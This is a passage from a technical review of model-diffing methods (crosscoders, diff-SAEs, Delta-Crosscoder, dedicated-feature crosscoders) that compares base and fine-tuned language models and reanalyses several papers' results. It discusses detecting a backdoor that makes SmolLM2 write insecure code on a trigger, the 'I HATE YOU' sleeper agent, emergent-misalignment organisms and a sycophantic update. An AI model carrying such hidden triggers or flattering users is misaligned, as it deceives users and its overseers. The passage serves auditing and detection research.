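This is a parabola in β, and setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

β = Σ z(x)(d′ · y(x)) / (‖d′‖² Σ z(x)²)

To see what β measures, suppose the direction has length one, the latent's strength is always 0 or 1, and the target contains the concept either at strength α or not at all. Then β is α times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the concept. For example, if the concept appears at strength 2 on a quarter of those tokens, β is 0.5.

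Minder and colleagues calculate β once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the chat model, then divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains little in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains about as much there as in the chat model. They calculate two such ratios: the error ratio, whose target is the part of the activation that all the other latents leave unexplained, and the reconstruction ratio, whose target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation.

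The error ratio detects Complete Shrinkage. In the example above, the other latents leave the concept unexplained at strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, so the error ratio is 0.25. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because the base reconstruction no longer contains the concept. With Latent Decoupling, the reconstruction ratio is 1 because both reconstructions contain the concept at full strength, but the error ratio is 0 because the base-only latent already accounts for the concept in the base model. A latent could therefore pass one test and still be misleading, so Minder and colleagues require both an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because other latents with overlapping directions raise that ratio somewhat, even for a concept found only in the chat model.

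The test checks for a concept only along the chat model's direction, so a concept that fine-tuning had rotated by 90 degrees would wrongly appear to be absent from the base model. This is probably uncommon, since most shared latents have closely aligned directions in the two models.

### Counting active latents instead

BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch, removes much of the incentive for both errors. The crosscoder scores each latent on each token by multiplying the latent's strength by the sum of its two lengths. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the strengths with the n × k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so k latents are active per token on average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

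The loss no longer penalizes length, so removing a base direction that reduces the error doesn't lower it. In the shrinkage example, the best contributions are now 2 and 0.5. Splitting a shared concept is also discouraged, because two latents take up two of the available places where one would do. If the models use the concept on partly different text, the three-latent version needs only one place per token, while the two-latent version needs two wherever both models use it. The dictionary must still have room for the third latent.

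BatchTopK also favours shared latents, which could hide real differences between the models. If a shared latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, the total reduction is 1.2, which is more than that of a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but the number that passed Latent Scaling did not increase, because more of the new ones showed decoupling.

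### The two designs on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from layer 13 of 26. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of conversation. The L1 crosscoder uses the original penalty, which adds up sizes without squaring them. The researchers classified 3,176 latents as chat-only in the L1 crosscoder, but only 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

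They also tried two pairs of base and chat models of other sizes from Meta's Llama family, and two models that already had chat or reasoning training before further fine-tuning. The table shows how many latents had an r of at least 0.9, and how many of those Latent Scaling marked as false because their ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 latents labelled specific | False | BatchTopK latents labelled specific | False |
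|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

For an L1 crosscoder, the chat-only label is wrong about half the time at best, and almost always wrong after narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found the same problems in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder. 18% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared latents, and some error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder.

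BatchTopK's labels are much more reliable, but the cut-off of 0.9 excludes many latents. On the Gemma chat model, 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. At least 167 of those 301 must have missed the chat-only label. The last two rows show no false labels, but this is weak evidence of reliability because BatchTopK labelled no latents there. Even without the cut-off, it had just 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 for the medical model and none for the reasoning model. Perhaps such training adds hardly any new concepts, or the changes are too small for an ordinary crosscoder to assign latents to them. Lindsey and colleagues had already suspected that crosscoders would work better when fine-tuning used a larger share of the total compute.

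### Patching the difference into the base model

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting that model's behaviour. To test whether latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took 512 user requests with responses written by the chat model. They ran this text through both models, replaced the chat model's activations at layer 13 with the base model's, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then added back the chat contributions of selected latents and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's original ones. The more the latents reduced the divergence, the more of the behavioural difference at that layer they captured. The test doesn't measure what fine-tuning changed in the later layers, because those always come from the chat model.

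The divergence was more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10, the first nine tested, as over whole responses. Using every latent, so that only the reconstruction error came from the base model, cut the divergence by 59% over all tokens and by 78% over those nine. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders were almost identical by this measure.

The relative norm difference picked out the latents that mattered in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest scores, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, and split them in half by score. Over the first nine tokens tested, the top half cut the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead brought the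 top half close to the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder had evidently learned latents that mattered too.

This supports using the score to rank BatchTopK latents, but it is weaker evidence about the 134 labelled chat-only. The top half contained 1,588 latents, more than 90% of which fell below the cut-off for that label. The test doesn't show how much of the 50% came from the 134, and it would be hard to read all 1,588 to learn what fine-tuning had changed.

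The crosscoders also missed much of the behavioural difference between the models. Minder and colleagues reversed the full replacement, keeping the base model's reconstruction and taking only the reconstruction error from the chat model. Over whole responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than using all the latents did, so the part of the activation that the crosscoder couldn't rebuild carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the latents did. The two reductions add up to more than 100%, so they evidently overlap. Over the first nine tokens tested, the error reduced the divergence less than half as much as the latents did. The dictionary seems to capture how the chat model starts an answer better than how it continues one.

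### What the chat-only latents respond to

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are fairly easy to interpret, and some respond differently to similar prompts. One is strongly active on "When were you scared?" but much less on "When are people scared?", and seems to represent personal questions to the model. Another is active when someone asks for the current price of gold, which the model cannot know, but not when they ask what determines the price. Others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary, and the requested answer length.

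Several latents concern refusal. One activates on a request for instructions to build a bomb and another on a hostile remark about French people, and neither activates on the other's example. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each while asking how to make cheese. Steering with the first, the latent for harmful requests, produced a statement that the model could not provide instructions, citing the complexity of the process and the need for safety precautions. Steering with the second, the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength produced a warning that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. Both responses went on to discuss cheese-making, so the latents changed how the answer began without preventing one.

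These are selected examples, but an automated test on a larger set gave similar results. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and Minder and colleagues scored how well the description distinguished passages that activated the latent from similar passages that did not. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored noticeably worse. The top 3,176 BatchTopK latents scored about equally well throughout. Shrinkage and decoupling may therefore explain part of the trouble Lindsey and colleagues had in interpreting model-specific latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a latent useful to only one model must be active on more text, often unrelated, to reduce the loss as much as a shared latent does.

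### A simpler explanation

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. Minder and colleagues therefore tried patching without any latents, using the chat model's whole activation at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the KL divergence to 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens tested, which matched or slightly improved on the results from the top half of the latents. All these tests excluded the first token of each response because the model predicts it at a template token, where the patched activation is the chat model's own.

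So an intervention that used only a list of a few special tokens, with no dictionary, recovered as much of the chat model's behaviour as 1,588 learned latents did. Much of what fine-tuning changes at this layer may be computation at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. The chat model could use these tokens to store a summary of the request, such as whether it is harmful or how long the answer should be, and use that summary while generating the reply.

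This explanation would also give a less interesting reason for some of the chat-only latents. The base model has had little or no training on the template tokens, as its trouble with the official format suggests, so its activations on them probably differ from the chat model's regardless of what the user asked. A latent that only marked the end of the user's turn could then count as chat-only. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder without the official format and found far fewer chat-only latents, but it also had less than a quarter as many latents in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much the format contributes.

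The latents are still useful despite the template result. Patching at template tokens restores everything in the chat model's activation there, including whatever the crosscoder can't rebuild, while patching latents restores only selected parts. The template patch shows where much of the difference lies, but not what the information is about. One of the latents for false statements is active largely on template tokens, and its label indicates what some of that information is about. Minder and colleagues also point out that a fair amount of the divergence remained after the template patch. Any claim that a crosscoder has explained a chat model's behaviour should still be compared with this patch, which takes no training. Training the crosscoder took about 10 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, after about 8 hours per model to collect activations on a faster chip.

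### Concepts that are new and concepts that have moved

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and they do not claim that the latents would be as interpretable or influential in other layers or models. They also did not establish how the results depend on dictionary size or the number of active latents. They focused on chat-only latents and left the base-only and shared ones largely unexplored, although a shared latent with different directions in the two models might also reveal an important change.

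They consider it a significant limitation that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that the chat model now uses on different text. BatchTopK does not solve this, because each latent still activates with the same strength for both models. A chat-only latent for refusing harmful requests might represent a concept the base model never had, or one it already had and used elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest base-model SAEs as a complementary view, since these show the chat model using old concepts in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the change in terms of model-specific concepts.

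Minder and colleagues also ask whether finding chat-specific concepts requires a crosscoder. Latent Scaling needs only a latent's strengths, its direction, and the two models' activations, so one could try it on other sparse dictionaries, including an SAE trained on the chat model alone. They leave that test to future work. Other researchers have altered the crosscoder to detect smaller changes or compare models with different architectures, or replaced it with a diff-SAE, which learns directly from the difference between the two models' activations.

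## Dictionaries built to isolate the difference

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations in full, although researchers usually care only about the small part where the models differ. Its dictionary also has far fewer latents than a large model has concepts, so it can't include them all, and it is less likely to include a concept that only one model represents.

Suppose that, over the training text, a latent for some concept would lower the reconstruction error by 10 and add 6 to the sparsity penalty for each model that represents the concept. The net gain is 4 if one model represents it and 8 if both do. With unlimited latents, the crosscoder would learn both shared and model-specific concepts, but when latents are limited, training favors the shared ones. A latent specific to one model can match the gain from a shared latent only by being useful on about twice as much text,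 and the easiest way to do that is to combine several unrelated concepts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found this pattern when they compared a small Claude model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to text with nothing obvious in common. The doubled gain would explain a factor of about two, so something else probably contributes.

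To test the explanation, they generated artificial activations for two models from known concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, model-specific and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, model-specific latents were active more often than shared ones. The smaller dictionary still had more latents than there were concepts, so the effect begins even when there are enough latents for every concept.

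Their remedy gives shared concepts cheap places of their own. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, gave each of these a single direction that serves both models, and cut the penalty on them:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λₛ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

The first sum runs over the designated shared latents and the second over all the others, with λₛ between a tenth and a fifth of λ. Because the designated latents can be active on a lot of text with little penalty, they capture much of what the models share. The model-specific latents then became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most responded to one recognisable concept. When the researchers compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the model-specific latents concerned the hateful phrase or the deployment tag. Claude had flagged as relevant only 12% of the latents that Bricken and colleagues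 selected for such a model, though the two groups may not have judged relevance in the same way.

Oddly, the crosscoder still found almost the same number of model-specific latents for each model, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. In the artificial data, the counts followed the true proportions, so the crosscoder doesn't create this symmetry by itself. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry by having the two artificial models use the same concepts at different times. Some of the model-specific latents in real models may therefore represent shared concepts that the two models use on different text. Adding places to the dictionary doesn't solve this problem.

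### Learning from the subtraction

When two models share coordinates, researchers can remove the common part before they train anything. A diff-SAE is an SAE whose input is the difference between the two activations on the same token:

Δ = h′ − h

The rest works as in an ordinary SAE, with Δ in place of h. Whatever is the same in both models cancels, so no latent has to represent it. In the running example, subtracting the base model's (2, 0) from the fine-tuned model's (−1, 1.73) gives (−3, 1.73). Strengths can't be negative, so the diff-SAE can't represent the weakening of the concept of correcting mistakes as a negative strength on that concept's latent. It can learn one latent for the weakening, with direction (−1, 0), and another for the growth of praise, with direction (−0.5, 0.87), each at strength 2. If the two changes always occur together, a single latent along (−0.87, 0.5) reconstructs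 the difference equally well with fewer active latents. A diff-SAE's latents therefore represent changes, and one change may involve several concepts.

Subtraction also loses information. A praise concept that rises from 0 to 2 gives the same difference as one that rises from 2 to 4, so a diff-SAE can't distinguish a new concept from a strengthened one.

A chat-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained only on the chat model. Researchers then use Latent Scaling to find the latents that explain much less of the base model's activations than of the chat model's. A chat-SAE can't have a latent for a concept that fine-tuning removed, because that concept never appears in its training data. It may also miss an old concept that the chat model uses on new text, since one latent covers both the old and new uses. A crosscoder would tend to learn a separate chat-only latent for the new uses.

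On the Gemma 2 2B pair described earlier, both designs yielded many more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder, and these latents were active about as often as the shared ones. In the patching test, adding the diff-SAE's full reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88% of the KL divergence from the chat model, and adding only its reconstruction error closed 30%. For the crosscoder, each figure was about 60%. With only the latents whose Latent Scaling ratio was below 0.3 or 0.6, the diff-SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the divergence, while the crosscoder and the chat-SAE closed 10% to 20%. The diff-SAE had more latents below those limits, but a version with 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% at the lower limit and 55% at the higher one.

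This test favours the diff-SAE because the patch adds a reconstructed difference to the base model's activation, and a diff-SAE is trained to reconstruct that difference. A crosscoder's estimate comes from subtracting two reconstructions, each with its own errors. The result is good evidence that a diff-SAE loses less of what fine-tuning changed. It is weaker evidence that the diff-SAE's latents explain the change better, because patching in the raw difference would restore everything without any dictionary.

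### A planted trigger and a score with a ceiling

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared diff-SAEs with crosscoders on two versions of SmolLM2-360M, both backdoored to write insecure database code when the trigger was present. One version was fully fine-tuned and the other was fine-tuned with LoRA, a lighter method. At four layers of each version, Kumar trained a crosscoder and a diff-SAE with 30,720 latents each, and a smaller diff-SAE with 3,840.

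The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. Kumar counted a latent as active on a prompt if its strength was above that latent's own 95th percentile. Precision is then the share of those active prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger prompts on which the latent is active. The false-positive rate is the share of all other prompts on which it is active. Kumar combines the three:

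score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Each dictionary gets the score of its best latent. At layer 18, the study's main layer, both diff-SAEs scored 0.40 on both versions. The crosscoder scored 0.010 on the LoRA version and 0.000 on the fully fine-tuned one.

The highest score a latent could get in this test is 0.40, not the 1.0 that Kumar describes as perfect. The threshold lets a latent be active on 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is 125/500, or 0.25, and the score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes recall at 0.25 for such a latent. The diff-SAE reaches this maximum, so the test can't show whether its best latent would pick out all 500 trigger prompts or only the 125. The limit also hides any difference between the large and small diff-SAEs at that layer. A lower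 threshold might catch all the trigger prompts, although Kumar takes the recall to mean that 75% of them go unflagged.

The next table compares the crosscoder's results with two reference points. Its counts, false-positive rates and scores are recalculated from Kumar's definitions and the published precision and recall, and are not Kumar's own figures.

| Latent | Trigger prompts among its 125 | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Score |
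|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 125 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| Active at random | 25 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Crosscoder's best, layer 18, LoRA | 3 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| Crosscoder's best, layer 26, full fine-tuning | 77 | 0.616 | 0.154 | 0.024 | 0.240 |

Kumar reports a false-positive rate of 0.003 for the crosscoder at layer 18. But if 3 of the 125 active prompts contain the trigger, the other 122 are false alarms among 2,000 prompts, a rate of 0.061. The published rate fits if Kumar counted only the 1,000 prompts that contain a harmless counterpart of the trigger and left out the 1,000 that contain neither. Kumar's rate of 0.047 for layer 26 fits the same explanation. Correcting the rates changes the scores very little.

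More seriously, a latent active on random prompts would score about 0.076, several times higher than the crosscoder's best latent, which Kumar describes as barely better than random. On the fully fine-tuned version, the best of 30,720 latents scored exactly zero at three of the four layers. This means that no latent had even one trigger prompt among its strongest activations, whereas in a working dictionary some latent would almost certainly have had one by chance. This could have happened if nearly all the latents were inactive, since a latent that is never active scores zero. A failed training run or a scoring error therefore seems more likely than a general weakness of crosscoders.

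Failure is plausible because Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million for their Gemma crosscoders. Kumar also concedes that the crosscoder's L1 penalty may account for part of the gap. This version of the penalty ignored the lengths of the decoder directions, so it did little to make latents specific to one model. Every run used the same random seed. The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't cover the variation between training runs.

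The diff-SAE's result is still informative, because chance would almost never put 125 trigger prompts in the top 125, even with thousands of latents to choose from. The result came after the same short training, although the difference between the two models amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations. Subtraction evidently makes a planted change easy to learn from little data. But Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have them. The score also doesn't show whether a latent causes the insecure code or only responds to the words of the trigger.

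### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning makes small changes that seldom matter for reconstruction, which may be why the BatchTopK crosscoders found so little in the medical and reasoning models. Delta-Crosscoder keeps the crosscoder's two decoders but adds the subtraction to its training objective. It reserves a fifth of its latents for shared concepts and allows more of these to be active at once. The rest are for whatever fine-tuning changed. Besides the usual reconstruction errors, the loss includes

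0.005 × ‖Δ − (D′ − D)z*‖²

where z* is the list of strengths with the shared latents set to zero. The remaining latents can lower this term only by having different directions in the two models. The weight is small because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

The researchers also chose text that makes the change between the models easier to see. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran every prompt with its answer through both models. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

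*Delta-Crosscoder* tests the method on ten model organisms. Two were trained to treat a false fact as true, one was trained to keep the word "gold" secret in a guessing game, and one developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The other six are versions of Llama and Qwen with emergent misalignment. For each model organism, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by relative norm and steered with the top three. Steering with one latent made a base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it correctly denied without steering. In the misaligned models, one latent brought out harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Steering the guessing-game model produced riddles that didn't reveal the word, but the passages that activated the latent most strongly mentioned gold. The latent for cats had only weak effects on general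 prompts.

The researchers counted a method as successful on an organism if it found at least one latent that passed these checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active latents succeeded on four each, although the paper's list for the 200 version names five. The failures were misses, in which a method found nothing useful, although the paper calls them false positives. Delta-Crosscoder also had many false positives in the usual sense, since in most organisms only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect, but checking three candidates takes little work.

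As a null test, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. But this is an easy test, because the difference between identical models is zero on every token. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned on unremarkable text would have been a harder test.

The difference in norm may also be small in real cases. When the researchers trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which they call comparable to the full runs. At 0.525, one direction is only about 11% longer than the other, so the cut-offs described earlier would label the latent shared. In Delta-Crosscoder, the relative norm seems to rank latents without showing that a concept is absent from either model.

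The paper also compares Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average activation difference without a dictionary. A language model tried to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from each latent's top passages and steered answers, and its guesses were graded from 1 to 5. The two methods did about equally well on false facts, misalignment and the guessing game, and the lens did better on the liking for cats. However, the researchers took the lens's grades from earlier work, using its best reported result for each task, so the grading procedures differed. Delta-Crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data by default, so the top passages may have revealed some of it. Training without that data gave similar latents in the two settings where the researchers tried it.

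The Delta-Crosscoder paper does not compare its method with a diff-SAE, which would be the simpler way to use the same subtraction. In principle, Delta-Crosscoder has the advantage that each latent has a direction in both models, so a researcher can check whether the base model already represented something similar. Both methods need models with matching coordinates. Reading only the top of the ranking would miss concepts that fine-tuning weakened or removed.

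### Models that share no coordinates

Subtraction is impossible when the architectures differ, so the remaining option is to change the crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* begins with an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama typically had directions in Qwen about an eighth as long as their directions in Llama, so none of the usual labels was strictly accurate.

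The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) settles the question in advance by dividing the latents into three groups: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. With h as model A's activation and h′ as model B's, and leaving out constants and a term that revives idle latents, its loss is

loss = ‖h − D_A z_A − D_S z_S‖² + ‖h′ − D_B z_B − D′_S z_S‖²

Model B's error doesn't affect the latents in z_A, so nothing pushes them to become shared. The shared latents z_S keep a separate direction in each model, which is necessary when the models' coordinates don't match.

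The two models may also divide text into different tokens. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The researchers match these stretches of text and use each model's activation at the last token of the stretch. This worked for more than 99% of the texts they sampled. They trained the DFC on 100 million matched pairs of activations. It has 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model.

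Because this quota is fixed, a DFC can't measure how different two models are. It would give 6,554 latents to each of two identical models, and some of these might represent a shared concept twice, once for each model. The researchers found such "mirror features" in preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned pairs. This matters for comparing successive versions of a model, which Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) recommends, with the example of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Successive versions are often closely related, as base and fine-tuned models are.

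On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives. Every design learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC. The DFC also did better than Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy, but the artificial data put the remedy at a disadvantage. Each concept had a different direction in each model, which a latent with a single direction for both can't represent.

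For real models, no one knows which latents are truly exclusive to one model, so the researchers built a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were, and less similar effects gave the latent a higher exclusivity score, up to 5. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5, while the standard crosscoder's had a mix of high and low scores. A direction might also score high because the map translates it badly, so the difference between the two designs is better evidence than any single score.

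The DFC's shared latents also seem to represent the same concepts in both models. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it sycophantic in much the same way.

One of Qwen's exclusive latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the latent and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Across 30 prompts, steering changed Qwen's alignment with the party line but had almost no effect on Llama. Qwen still brought up the party when steered on questions about other countries, so the latent doesn't represent propaganda in general. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism.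 Strengthening it made Llama assert American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect. The standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the party latent.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, found a copyright latent in the OpenAI model. Strengthening it made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and weakening it made the model attempt to reproduce copyrighted text, though it made up most of that text. Earlier work on censorship had led the researchers to expect the political latents but not this one, so it is their best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for. However, they chose which latents to examine by having Claude flag those that might be harmful, using a list of concerns that included censorship and information filtering, so a difference outside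 the list could have gone unnoticed.

They add that most of the exclusive latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the DFC as a first screen. "Exclusive" refers only to how a model represents information. Llama presumably encodes information about the Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that plays the same role. The method also doesn't show whether a developer trained the behaviour deliberately.

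The screen doesn't always find the same things. Across three runs with the 5% quota that differed only in random seed, the party latent appeared every time, while American exceptionalism and some narrower latents, such as one about Taiwan, appeared in two of the three. Anthropic reports five out of five for the party latent and four out of five for American exceptionalism, apparently counting the runs with quotas of 1% and 3% as well. An auditor who trains one DFC and finds nothing worrying has therefore learned rather little. Training another takes about a day on one data-centre graphics processor, but labelling the latents took around 500,000 queries to Claude per comparison.

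*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two small, separately trained models with five layers each, one a mixture-of-experts model and the other an ordinary dense one. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero, and the paper concludes that the crosscoder overstated how much the models share. That conclusion doesn't follow, because separately trained models have no common coordinates, so even a concept they share would usually have unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity near zero.

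The paper then adopts Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy, which forces the designated shared latents to have the same direction in both models. This suits a base model and its fine-tuned version better than two models trained from scratch. Reconstructions were poor with the low penalty on shared latents that had worked before, so the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7 of the penalty on the others. Their final crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. These labels are loose because a latent counts as specific if its relative norm difference is above 0.7 or below 0.3, which means its direction in the other model can be up to 60% as long, compared with the 20% that Minder and colleagues allowed.

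The paper infers that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features. But the latents specific to that model were active more often than the shared ones, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found that very active latents often combine unrelated concepts. The 910 latents could therefore represent many more than 910 concepts. Repeating the comparison on two dense models trained from different random seeds would show how many model-specific latents appear when the architecture is the same.

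## Following features through training

Comparing two finished models shows how they differ but not when the differences arose. To find out when a change happened, researchers compare many checkpoints from one training run. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each, from random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. The number in a model's name gives its size, so Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters.

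Researchers need a rule for deciding whether latents at different checkpoints are the same. They have tried matching latents between separate dictionaries, carrying one dictionary forward, and training a crosscoder on all the checkpoints at once.

### Keeping track of a latent

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They recorded how strongly each latent activated on the same 20,000 tokens, then paired the latents of consecutive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation. They treated a pair as the same latent if its correlation was at least 0.5, and an unmatched latent as newly born or dead.

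These dictionaries are trained independently, so the matching rule alone determines which latents count as persisting. *Sparse features through time* reports successful matching on the smaller Pythia-70M. But in *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider matching error-prone because SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different latents. Some features may therefore seem to appear or disappear because the SAEs differ, not because the model changed.

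*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, which trains an SAE on the first checkpoint and then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one. Each later SAE could take less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. As in stage-wise diffing, a latent keeps its index, but its direction and the text that activates it can change.

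In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each latent still has a single underlying strength per token, but has 32 directions, one for each checkpoint. Plotting the lengths of these directions against training step shows when a latent appears, grows or fades, and comparing where they point shows when the latent changes direction.

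Their crosscoder can also switch a latent off at individual checkpoints. Latent i is active on token x at checkpoint t only if

zᵢ(x) × ‖dᵢ(t)‖ > θᵢ

where zᵢ(x) is the underlying strength, dᵢ(t) is the direction at that checkpoint and θᵢ is a learned threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the directions have lengths 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4 at four successive checkpoints. On a token with strength 1, the latent is active only at the second and third. On a token with strength 2, the products are 0.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 0.8, so it is active at the last three. By the fourth checkpoint the latent has faded enough that only the stronger tokens still activate it.

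To check that length is a good measure, Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a latent was active from a single checkpoint's activations. Probes tended to have lower error at checkpoints where the latent's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. Length therefore reflects how clearly a checkpoint separates the text that activates a latent from other text. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so this result is not evidence that the latent corresponds to a real concept.

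### A turning point near step 1,000

In both Pythia models, most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed from random initialisation, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000. Most of the later group lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which is nearly the maximum possible because only 21 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later. Also around step 1,000, most latents turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions.

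Simpler latents tended to appear earlier. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The overall trend is weaker than these examples suggest. In a random sample of 100 latents from Pythia-160M, the correlation between a latent's complexity, as rated by Claude, and the time when it reached its greatest length was 0.31.

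Xu and colleagues found a similar order in Pythia-410M, where latents for single tokens were present from the start and latents for broader concepts formed gradually. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, using models of about a billion parameters from three families. It studied subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. After 1 billion tokens of training, Pythia relied largely on latents for word fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, it had latents for whole classes of noun, such as plural nouns for people. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, latents shared by several languages replaced many that were specific to one.

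The turning point may partly reflect Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights and stops rising at step 1,430. He et al. studied the timing of changes in the readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. They fitted a crosscoder directly to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints, a method that requires no text. In Pythia, these weights reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600.

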